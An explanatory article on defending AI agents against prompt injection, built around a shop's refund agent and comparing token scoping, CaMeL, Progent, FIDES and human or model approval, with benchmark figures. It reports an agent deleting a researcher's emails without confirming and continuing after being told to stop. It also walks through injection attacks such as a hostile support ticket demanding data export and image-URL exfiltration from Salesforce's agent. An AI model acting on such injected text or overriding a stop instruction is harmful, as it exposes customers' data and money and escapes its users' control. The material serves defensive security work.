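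Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker of about 160 lines to show that the pieces work together. It issues a new, narrower token at each delegation, ties it to the receiving agent's identity, and checks every tool call. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could carry out 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one token. The set-up determines the size of this difference, since 8,100 is the number of actions the researchers created and 1.5 is the average size of the tasks they delegated. The useful result is that adding tools to the environment doesn't increase what a compromised sub-agent can do.

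The broker accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens, and each decision took about 2.6 microseconds. A stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity, so the protection can be no stronger than the proof of identity it relies on.

A broker that checks scope can stop an agent from going beyond its task, but it can't detect a bad refund that the task permits, so the researchers' claim that the broker blocks the confused deputy needs qualifying. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They did not release the broker's code or test the broker with a live model.

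Deployed systems may be further behind than the specifications. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 remote MCP servers, over 40% of which offered tools without authentication. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

The standards are at different stages. The IETF published OAuth token exchange in 2020 and DPoP in 2023, while OAuth 2.1 is still a draft. The IETF's working group on workload identity has adopted the proposal by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own draft, AIMS, which is not yet an approved standard. Carleton's proposal is an individual draft, and most of its sections are placeholders. The OpenID Foundation's whitepaper is guidance, not a standard. The shop could build most of the refund example from existing parts, but it would have to decide how to combine them.

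### Stopping the agent and revoking its access

Suppose staff notice suspicious refunds at 10:03 and want to end the agent's access. Each of the obvious measures leaves something running.

| Measure | What ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent's task | New calls from that task | Tokens already issued, and work handed to other agents |
| Stop the broker from issuing tokens | New access through the broker | The running agent, with the tokens it already has |
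| Revoke a token | Its use wherever services learn of the revocation | Its use at other services, tokens already obtained in exchange for it, and operations under way |
| Disable the agent's identity | New logins by the agent | Open sessions and tokens already issued |

How soon a service rejects a revoked token depends on how it checks tokens. Some services query the authorization server to see whether a token is still active, so they can refuse it soon after it is revoked. Others verify the signature and expiry time themselves, which is faster and works even if the authorization server is down, but they accept a revoked token until it expires. Kasselman and colleagues recommend notifying these services through the Shared Signals Framework, and they prohibit the use of stored decisions after a notice arrives.

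They also describe short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation. How well this works depends on what the token allows. An agent that issues 500 refunds in ten minutes can issue 250 in five. A broad refund token with five minutes left could therefore still cost the shop 250 × $200 = $50,000, while the token for the lamp could cost it at most $60.

Delegation makes revocation harder because one grant may have produced several others. In the system that Ibrahim and Li propose, removing Alice's delegation to Planner also cuts off DocReader and Copilot at their next check, unless another person has delegated to them separately. However, every check needs the central engine, so the agents can't work if it fails.

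OpenAI advises revoking the narrowest grant involved, then verifying that any delegated work has ended. Microsoft recommends practising the whole procedure, including undoing what the agent did. Separate identities also make revocation easier. If five agents share a key, staff can't revoke it for one without stopping the other four, and they may hesitate while a manipulated agent keeps issuing refunds.

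### Misuse within the permitted scope

Scott is sceptical of vendors who suggest that managing an agent's identity is enough to secure what it does. An agent can prove who it is and still have no good reason to see the data it requests. Otsuka and colleagues make the same objection to credentials in general, because verifying what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do.

In the refund example, an attacker buys a lamp for $60, claims it arrived broken, and adds text that persuades the agent to skip the usual request for a photograph. The agent asks for a token for that order. The authorization server issues one with every field correct, and the refund tool accepts it.

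Defenders of scoped credentials can reply that the shop has lost only $60, whereas the same manipulation could previously have cost it $100,000 an hour. If the tokens for customer records and email are equally narrow, the attacker can read only one customer's record and write to only one address. But an attacker with many orders can repeat the trick, and a thousand false $60 claims would cost the shop $60,000, so the payment company's hourly cap is still worth having.

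The shop can also trace what happened. Kasselman and colleagues require logs to record the agent, the party it acted for, the resource, the requested action, the decision and an identifier that links related events. Staff could start from one bad refund, find the ticket behind it and look for others like it. With a shared key, they might see only that the shop had issued a refund. A log won't undo a disclosure or prove that the ticket manipulated the model, and the customer account may itself be stolen.

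This reply holds only if the attacker can't influence the limits written into each token. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn a task into a list of required permissions, but their proposal doesn't cover how. If the agent reads the ticket before choosing which order to name, and the authorization server grants any request from a genuine agent, a manipulated agent can request 500 narrow tokens one after another. Each token would cover one order for five minutes, but together they would allow everything the old key did.

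The shop can prevent this by having the authorization server look up the limits itself. The ticket system records which customer account opened the ticket, and the order database records what that customer bought and paid. The server can then refuse a token for anyone else's order, or for a second refund on the same lamp, whatever the model requests. Staff would have to handle legitimate exceptions, such as gifts.

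## Fixing permissions before the agent reads outside content

Even without a broad key, a manipulated agent can request one narrow token after another, because it reads the ticket before it decides which order to name. The shop could instead decide what the agent may do before the agent reads anything. On this view, an agent's permissions should depend only on the user's request. The request comes from someone the system trusts and exists before any outside text arrives, so an attacker couldn't have influenced it. What the agent reads later may help it carry out the request but shouldn't widen its permissions.

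If someone tells a personal assistant to "email Alice the minutes of Monday's meeting", the assistant only needs to read one document and send one email, even if the minutes mention an urgent bank transfer. The support agent is a harder case, because tickets are the only requests it gets and anyone can send them. The trusted request therefore has to come from the shop, and the ticket itself counts as data. The request could be a standing instruction to which the ticket system adds a number, such as "Handle ticket 20418. Refund the item if the customer reports that it arrived broken, and reply to the customer."

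### Separating planning from reading

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, applies this view fairly strictly. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published it in 2025. It uses two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program step by step. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends the design, describes how the parts work together:

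1. A "privileged" model receives the trusted request and writes a plan. The plan is a program in a restricted form of Python that specifies which tools to call and how data passes between them. The model hasn't seen any outside data at this point.
2. The interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, such as a date in an email, a "quarantined" model reads the text. This model can't call tools. The interpreter stores its answer in a variable, so the text can't send instructions back to the privileged model.
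4. Every value carries labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call. The policies are ordinary Python functions, so a persuasive ticket has no effect on them.

Simon Willison proposed the division between the two models, which is known as the dual LLM pattern. It prevents outside text from adding steps to the plan, but it doesn't protect the data those steps use. If a plan sends a document to an address found in an email, whoever wrote the email can change the destination without changing the plan. The labels and policies are meant to catch such changes.

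CaMeL calls its labels "capabilities", although they are tags on data and not the unforgeable references that Hardy wanted. They do provide a record, kept outside the model, of what each value is for and where it came from. Miller and his co-authors thought a program with several keys needs such a record.

### One hostile ticket

Suppose ticket 20418 is the hostile ticket described earlier, which reports a broken lamp and asks the agent to email customer records to an outside address. The shop uses CaMeL, and the privileged model has written a plan like this one, in which `ask_reader` passes text to the quarantined model:

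```
ticket  = read_ticket(20418)
order   = latest_order(ticket.account)
broken  = ask_reader(ticket.text, "Is the item broken?", yes_or_no)
if broken:
    refund(order, order.price)
address = ask_reader(ticket.text, "Where should the reply go?")
reply   = ask_reader([ticket.text, order], "Draft a reply.")
send_email(address, reply)
```

The instruction to export customer records has no effect because the plan has no step that reads other customers' records, and the quarantined model, which reads the instruction, has no tools. The system never attempts the export, so no policy has to block it.

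The plan still has a weakness, because it takes the reply address from the text of the ticket, and the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. When the interpreter reaches the last line, the reply contains order details, so its label allows only the shop and the account holder to read it. The shop's email policy requires every recipient to be a permitted reader, so it denies a call that would send the reply to the attacker. If the attacker opened the ticket in another customer's name, this protects that customer's order details.

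Two kinds of harm remain possible. The value of `broken` depends on what the ticket says, so a false claim still produces a refund for an undamaged lamp. The loss is limited to $60 because the price comes from the shop's database, but the policy can't block refunds that depend on a ticket without blocking all of them. The attacker can also influence the wording of the reply. If the ticket is in another customer's name and the reply goes to that customer's real address, the shop may ask that customer for card details. The policy allows this because the recipient is permitted to read the message. Fixed reply templates would prevent this, but customers with unusual questions would get less useful answers.

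The same separation can work between agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) gives an example in which one agent reads an injection in a database and reports it to a second agent, which coordinates the work. Both agents receive the text as tool output, so CaMeL treats it as untrusted in both.

### Rules over tools and arguments

CaMeL replaces the usual loop, in which an agent reads a result and then chooses its next action. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps that loop but checks each tool call before it runs. A language model turns the user's request into rules over tool names and arguments. One rule might allow a refund only if it is at most $200, and another might allow email only to the address on the customer's account. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

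The agent often learns something during the task that should change the rules, so the language model can propose updates. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that a policy P allows. An updated policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Changes that only narrow the policy take effect automatically. If the proposed policy P′ would allow any call that the current policy P does not, the change is an expansion and needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, compares the two policies. A misled model therefore can't widen the policy without approval, though it can still propose a bad rule.

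For ticket 20418, the shop's initial rules might allow refunds of up to $200 on the customer's own orders. After the agent finds that the lamp cost $60, an update can lower the limit to $60 without anyone's approval. If the hostile text leads the model to propose a rule that allows emailing an outside address, the solver classifies it as an expansion. An attacker might still get the model to narrow the rules so that they exclude the right order, but this would only make the agent fail at its task. The published rules apply to the arguments of each call separately, so something else has to stop the agent from repeating an allowed refund.

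*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises what appears to be an earlier version of Progent because hostile tool results may loosen the rules during an update. The approval step addresses this criticism only if the approver sometimes rejects an expansion. The criticism still applies if operators set Progent to approve every expansion automatically.

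### Tracking where information came from

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that also lets the agent choose its actions one at a time. FIDES controls which information may influence an action and which information an action may send out.

Each piece of data has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of permitted readers. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who could read both may read the result. For example, one order record is readable by the shop and Ana, and another by the shop and Ben. For a message based on both,

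{shop, Ana} ∩ {shop, Ben} = {shop},

so the agent can't send it to either customer. This rule also catches honest mistakes, since it doesn't matter whether an attacker or a confused model mixed up the records.

Reading untrusted text normally makes everything the agent does afterwards untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES hides the text in a variable, and the main model sees only the variable's name. The main model can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about the text. The answer can be restricted to a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer, for example, carries one bit of information, which leaves little room for an instruction. A policy may then let the agent act on that answer even though it came from an untrusted source.

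Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can block unwanted direct flows of confidential data. They don't claim to stop indirect flows, in which an observer infers something about the data from the tools the agent calls and the order of the calls.

### Hiding tools until a trusted step opens them

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) presents Risk-Aware Causal Gating, a method that limits which tools the model can call at each moment. Every tool has a description of what it requires, what it produces, how risky it is, and which authorization it needs. The software searches for a sequence of tools that leads to the goal and shows the model only the next ones. A risky tool stays hidden until a trusted step, such as confirmation by the user, supplies the authorization.

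The method fixes the conditions in advance, but the set of tools grows during the task. Its search penalizes risk, so it ranks a longer route through a confirmation step above a short route through a dangerous tool. If no trusted step can supply a missing authorization, the risky tool stays hidden and the software requests outside help.

Iyer and Babu acknowledge that the defence fails if outside text can forge the authorization. Some choices in their test environment also look permissive. For example, reading an email is enough to authorize deleting it, although they require the authorization to come from verified metadata and not from the email's text. They also don't claim to stop an agent from using an authorized tool with harmful arguments. For the shop, the refund tool might appear only once the ticket system has confirmed the customer's account, but another check would have to limit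 the amount.

| Design | What it limits | What it fixes in advance | What can change during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The sequence of calls and the data they use | The plan, before any outside text arrives, and the policies | The values in the plan and which of its branches runs |
| Progent | Tools and their arguments | Initial rules, based on the request | Rules can become narrower; wider rules need approval |
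| FIDES | Which data can influence a call or leave through it | Labels for data sources, and policies for tools | The agent's next step |
| Risk-Aware Causal Gating | Which tools the model can call | Each tool's risk and required authorization | Tools appear after trusted authorization |

Only CaMeL and Progent with its updates turned off derive a complete limit from the request. FIDES and the gating method apply the same rules to every request. But in all four, software outside the model decides whether a call goes ahead.

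### The first results

*AgentDojo* (2024) is a benchmark of 97 realistic tasks that an agent performs in a simulated office suite, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. In its 629 test cases, the data the agent reads contains hostile instructions. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that software then checks the resulting state of the environment, such as whether money has moved, to determine whether the agent completed the user's task or the attacker's.

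Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The approver in this test accepted every expansion, to imitate a careless user. When the researchers froze the initial rules, 2.5% of attacks succeeded, so rules based on the request alone blocked most of them. Only 6% of updates were expansions. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. The researchers had allowed all non-sensitive read-only tools. The shop's record look-up is also read-only, but the shop would have to count it as sensitive.

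The results for FIDES show more clearly how these protections reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Costa and colleagues also used GPT-4o and counted 152 real successes by attackers against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies turned on. When nobody attacked, the ordinary agent completed about 82% of tasks and FIDES about 52%, weighted by the number of tasks in each setting. An ordinary agent with the same policies but no hidden variables completed only about 41%, because the policies blocked many actions after it first read untrusted text. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before acting, handled the variables better and raised the score for travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

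These tests gave FIDES an advantage that the shop wouldn't have. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so they knew where the attacks would arrive. Someone labelling a real customer database has to guess which fields an attacker could use, and may label too many or too few as untrusted.

Iyer and Babu used their own synthetic benchmark, with 100 tools and simulated results. They tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS 120B, with 240 attacks on each. With the risk-based filter, the models never called a high-risk tool for the attacker, compared with 25% of attacks under a similar filter that ignored risk. Both rates were identical across models, as you would expect if the filter determines the outcome, since no model can call a tool that isn't available. The result confirms that the software works as designed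 but is little evidence of how well real tools would fit its descriptions.

The penalty for risk also needs tuning. With a low penalty, the software still exposed no unauthorized tools, but it failed half the tasks that required a risky tool. At the recommended setting, it completed all of them.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that CaMeL did substantially better against AgentDojo's attacks than three simpler defences: removing tools the task doesn't need, marking outside text, and repeating the user's request after that text. The paper describes CaMeL's loss of usefulness as comparatively modest.

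### Later tests

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) retested CaMeL and Progent with newer models and an attacker that adapted to the defence. The attacker could see only whether an injection had succeeded, and used another language model to revise it over six rounds. The researchers excluded AgentDojo's office suite, where agents often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. This left 57 tasks and 389 combinations of task and attack.

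The percentages below pool the published results for the other three settings. Usefulness is the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness without a defence | 89.5% | 63.2% | 70.2% |
| Usefulness with Progent | 78.9% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| Usefulness with CaMeL | 38.6% | 28.1% | 40.4% |
| Successful attacks without a defence | 16.5% | 34.7% | 1.8% |
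| Successful attacks with Progent | 4.6% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| Successful attacks with CaMeL | 0.5% | at most 0.3% | 0.5% |

At most 1.8% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL on any of the five models that Ma and colleagues tested. But three of the models lost between 30 and 51 percentage points of usefulness, which is hard to call modest. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that this loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code, and the evidence for that is mixed. With CaMeL, GPT-5.4-mini completed about 53% of tasks and the older GPT-4o-mini only 26%. But DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which completed nearly 90% of tasks without a defence, completed less than half as many with CaMeL.

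Progent kept most of the agents' usefulness but let more attacks through. On GPT-4o-mini, 7.7% of the adaptive attacks succeeded, while Shi and colleagues reported 1.0% for GPT-4o. Adaptation probably doesn't explain the difference, because AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded about as often (8.2%) in the new test. The weaker model and the different selection of tasks are more likely reasons. Ma and colleagues developed their attacks against a version of Progent that used a cheaper model to write its rules, so they regard their success rates as a lower bound.

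The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 show the trade-off the shop faces. Without any defence, 7 of the 389 attacks succeeded. CaMeL reduced this to 2, but it also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed from 40 to 23 out of 57. Judged only by the average rate, stopping 5 more attacks does not justify losing 17 tasks. The case for CaMeL is that its plan and policies still limit the damage when an attack succeeds, whereas an undefended agent can use every permission it has.

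Neither design did well on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose 60 tasks in coding, shopping and daily life are more open-ended. Progent reduced GPT-4o-mini's usefulness from 46.7% to 6.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 36.7% to 1.7%. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL there because it would have needed extensive policies for each setting. They cite the benchmark's creators, who found that agents with CaMeL carried out no attacks but also completed no tasks.

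A third design, ROPE, lost less usefulness. It blocks a call if the value of a sensitive argument came from untrusted content and not from the user. On AgentDyn it kept GPT-4o-mini's usefulness at 43.3% and let 2.9% of adaptive attacks through. Ma and some of the same co-authors also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be welcome. Still, the result suggests that checking a few important arguments can preserve more of an agent's usefulness than checking everything it does. The tests did not include FIDES or the gating method.

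### When the next step depends on the text

Weak models and imperfect rules partly explain these losses, but some tasks conflict with the approach itself. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls would complete it whatever the data is. "Summarize my latest three emails and send the summary to Alice" is data-independent because only the content of the message changes. "Check my email for a meeting request and add it to my calendar" isn't, because the agent has to read the emails to decide whether to create an event.

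They classify about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks as depending on data in this way. The share is 5% in the office suite but over 40% in banking and Slack. Some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. With FIDES, the agent correctly fails these tasks because reading the file makes the later payment untrusted.

Sometimes an action is permitted only because the agent did not read untrusted content. One task asked an agent to change a password if any transaction looked suspicious. The agent judged the transactions by their amounts, which counted as trusted, and never opened the untrusted subject lines, so the password change was permitted. A more careful check that included the subject lines would have blocked the change.

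The shop can handle many such cases by listing the possible outcomes in advance. The quarantined model could classify each ticket as a request for a refund, a replacement, a delivery update or help from a person, and the plan could contain a branch for each. The attacker then chooses among four options that the shop already accepts, which is two bits of influence. This works for routine tickets, but not when a customer attaches a manufacturer's recall notice whose procedure the shop has never seen, because the plan has no branch for it.

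Ma and colleagues divide tasks by how much the user leaves open. The user may state everything, name the action but leave details such as the amount to a document, or leave even the action to a document, as in "do everything on my to-do list". With no defence, the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the request stated everything and 87.5% when it left the action open. The second figure is rough, because only four of the 57 tasks in this test left the action open. Progent largely removed this difference, but partly because its rules for many open requests allowed the agent only to read, which also stops it from carrying out the user's own to-do list.

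Writing accurate rules for a task is a separate difficulty. But even with perfect rules, the shop can't know in advance what an unread document will require.

### Harm within the rules

The harms that remained with ticket 20418 occur in the other designs too. FIDES can keep an email from redirecting the agent, but the email may still cause the quarantined model to produce an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require the message itself to come from trusted data. That would prevent the altered summary, but also every other summary of an outside email.

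Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. Their example is a seller who manipulates a shopping agent into preferring the seller's product to other valid options. The rules are meant to allow such a purchase. Progent also does not check the agent's text answers, so an attacker could make the support agent tell its supervisor that a ticket needs no attention.

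These harms are smaller than the loss of a customer database, and the shop can often estimate them in advance. A 0% attack rate on a benchmark may not rule them out, because it covers only the attacks that the benchmark's checks recognise. Costa and colleagues inspected the attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful against FIDES, and reclassified some because the policy had allowed the action or because the attack had only changed text. That is reasonable for testing whether the policies work, but a person who received the altered text might still consider it harmful.

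### Labels, policies and adoption

Somebody has to write the policies and label the data. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a gateway that adds labels to existing MCP servers. For each tool, a developer has to specify the structure of its results, write a function that carries labels from the arguments to the results, and write or select a policy. This might take a few days for the support agent's three tools, but it would be much harder for a coding agent with a shell, because that one tool can run thousands of commands and each may mix data from several sources. Microsoft suggests inferring cautious labels from the descriptions that servers already attach to their tools, which takes less work but blocks more.

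Even so, such designs have started to reach ordinary products. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, and announced it in May 2026 in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). The feature is experimental, and developers have to turn it on. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has similar support behind an experimental setting that is also off by default. So far, it enforces policies only for selected tools from GitHub's own MCP server.

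The version in Copilot CLI is also simpler than CaMeL. It keeps one label for everything the agent has read and doesn't write a plan from the request. It can still stop some serious attacks. If the agent has read an issue from a public repository and a file from a private one, its context is both untrusted and private, and the policy blocks it from posting publicly. GitLost followed that pattern, so such a check should have stopped the leak if it had been active in the workflow and the labels had been right.

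Microsoft lists several limitations of the version in its Agent Framework. Once untrusted text enters the agent's context, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the text. The default setting reduces this problem by hiding untrusted results in variables, but this requires a second model call. More seriously, the framework treats data from any unlabeled tool as trusted and public. If the shop's developer forgot to label the tool that reads tickets, every ticket would count as trusted text, and the policies would let a hostile one through. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse the default for unlabeled tools.

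## Requiring a second decision or withholding access

The rules for ticket 20418 can cap a refund at $60, but they can't prevent a refund for a lamp that isn't broken. The shop could let the agent prepare refunds and have a supervisor complete them. It could also deny the agent some kinds or combinations of access, so that an attacker who misleads the agent gains less. Both approaches assume that attackers will sometimes mislead the model.

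### Separation of duty

Businesses divided sensitive work between people long before computers. David Clark and David Wilson brought the idea into computer security in their 1987 paper *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that companies worry more about fraud and error than about secrecy, and that separation of duty is one of their main defences. In a purchase, for example, different people authorize the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and approve the payment. An employee who invents a delivery then can't get money out of the company alone, but the employees could still do so by colluding.

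The support agent's refund tool could store each request as pending until a supervisor releases it under her own login. The agent must have no credential that can release a refund. In AuthorityLens's terms, a refund would then need two participants.

Telling the model to ask first doesn't have the same effect. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox without asking, and kept going when she told it to stop.

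The approval also has to apply to one exact request. Otherwise a manipulated agent could get approval for a $60 refund and then submit one for $200.

### What the approver has to see

If the supervisor's screen shows only "The support agent wants to use the email tool. Allow?", she has no basis for refusing, since the agent sends email all day. OpenAI advises companies to show reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. For refunds and bulk data, reviewers also need to see the amount.

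| | A refund | An email with an attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Pays out money that the shop may not recover | Sends a file outside the shop, which nobody can recall |
| Resource | Order 7311, one lamp | A file made from customer records |
| Amount | $60, the full price, with no earlier refund | 40,000 records |
| Destination | The card that paid for the order | An address that is on no customer's account |

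These facts should come from the shop's databases and from software that records the agent's actions. If the agent writes the description, an attacker who has misled the agent can influence what the supervisor reads.

An approver may need more than accurate facts about the last step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then ask to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so the approver can see the problem only by connecting the file to what went into it and to the user's original restriction.

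They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half of the requests were malicious.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
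| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The consequence statement may have helped further, but the adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval that includes zero. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

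The statement also has to be accurate. The researchers ensured this in the study, but in practice software has to trace which data went into which file. In a separate test, their monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A supervisor who relies on the statement would probably approve many of the violations the monitor missed.

### How often people approve

The volunteers knew that their only job was to judge requests, whereas people who use agents at work are usually trying to get something else done. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts concern safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they do read some requests, although they may reject a plan only because they prefer a different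 one.

A better test is whether people notice a dangerous request. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The model-based reviewer in Anthropic's "auto mode" setting blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

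People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, so having both check every command would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. The testers worked in an unfamiliar environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic sells the product that did better. Even so, the drop over the session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

Many users stop reviewing altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. For example, it showed a command that ran a script but not what the script would do.

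Fewer prompts may not solve this. Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected each action themselves, another had a model review the actions, and a third wrote standing rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group that wrote them blocked a smaller share of the overreaching actions than the group that reviewed each one, by 20.1 percentage points.

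The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so its members had to make most decisions during the day. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Fatigue had little time to build up over only 18 actions, so people seem to approve unnecessary actions for other reasons too, perhaps because the actions look helpful. The agent in this study overreached on its own initiative, and no attacker had written requests designed to look harmless.

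An imperfect approver can still reduce the shop's losses. Suppose a manipulated agent requests 500 refunds of $200 an hour, the most it can. Without an approver, the shop would lose $100,000 an hour. A supervisor who spends 33 seconds on each request gets through about 108 an hour. If she wrongly approves 24.2% of them, the shop loses about 26 × $200 = $5,200 an hour. If she spends two seconds on each and refuses only 13.6%, she can review all 500, and the shop loses 432 × $200 = $86,400 an hour. These rates come from other tasks, and a real supervisor might get suspicious after the tenth identical request, but the loss depends heavily on whether she reads the requests.

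### Using a model as the reviewer

Anthropic responded to its findings by moving most routine approvals from people to a model. By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

A reviewing model doesn't get tired, but an attacker may mislead it with the same text that misled the agent. Codex's reviewer has this weakness if the recent context it receives includes the attacker's text. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design that tries to avoid this problem by showing the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes tool results, where hostile text usually arrives, and the agent's explanations, which might persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. If a file contains an instruction to post the project's passwords to a website, the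 reviewer sees only the agent's attempt to send passwords somewhere the user never mentioned.

Because of this independence, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user didn't name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. Delegation can also weaken the separation, because a sub-agent's instructions come from another agent but look to its reviewer like a user's request. Anthropic therefore checks the work both when an agent hands it over and when the result comes back.

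Published miss rates for auto mode vary widely:

- In Anthropic's early tests, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.
- After a later round of attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, and the improvements that followed, it missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%.
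- Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a blog post, reports that it missed 81.0% in a test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Some actions got through as file edits, which auto mode allows inside the project without asking the reviewer.

Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Ambiguous requests produce this kind of error, which makes the last result less surprising.

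Anthropic also commissioned a test of 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off, so the test provides little evidence of how much the reviewer helped. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with a model reviewing actions. Full access also removes Codex's sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference.

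Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation that it stops prompt injection. In his blog collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, he imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a second package, which steals data, before running the tests. A reviewer would see an ordinary command that seems to be part of the user's task.

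The shop would have to adapt Anthropic's design, because if its harness presents each ticket as a user message, the reviewer will read the attacker's text. The harness should give the reviewer the shop's standing instruction and the order record, but not the ticket. The reviewer could then refuse a second refund on the same lamp, whatever the attacker writes. But it couldn't judge whether the customer had described the damage convincingly. A reviewer that reads the ticket could judge that, but the attacker could try to persuade it too.

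### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) argues that the only safe course is to avoid combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. The trifecta is therefore a reason to refuse certain combinations of access instead of reviewing their use.

Willison distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks. He thinks the outgoing channel is the easiest part to remove without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT takes this approach by limiting outgoing network requests with fixed rules that no model can override. An injection can still distort the answer, and OpenAI's security chief says the mode removes some functionality and isn't meant for everyone.

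Outgoing channels are easy to overlook. Willison describes an attack on Salesforce's AgentForce that resembles the shop's situation. Researchers put instructions in a public form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, it gathered customers' email addresses and added them to the web address of an image, so loading the image sent the email addresses to the researchers. Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, but one of those domains had expired, and the researchers had registered it.

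The support agent has all three parts of the trifecta. It needs to read tickets, so the shop has to restrict the records or the email tool. Letting the agent write only to the customer who opened the ticket isn't enough, because that customer may be the attacker, who would then receive other people's records at a permitted address. The shop therefore also has to let the agent open only the account that each ticket came from. It should also strip images and outside links from the messages.

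These limits would stop the theft of the customer database. The agent could still pay $100,000 an hour in false refunds, because the trifecta concerns data theft and the agent can issue a refund without revealing any data.

### The Rule of Two

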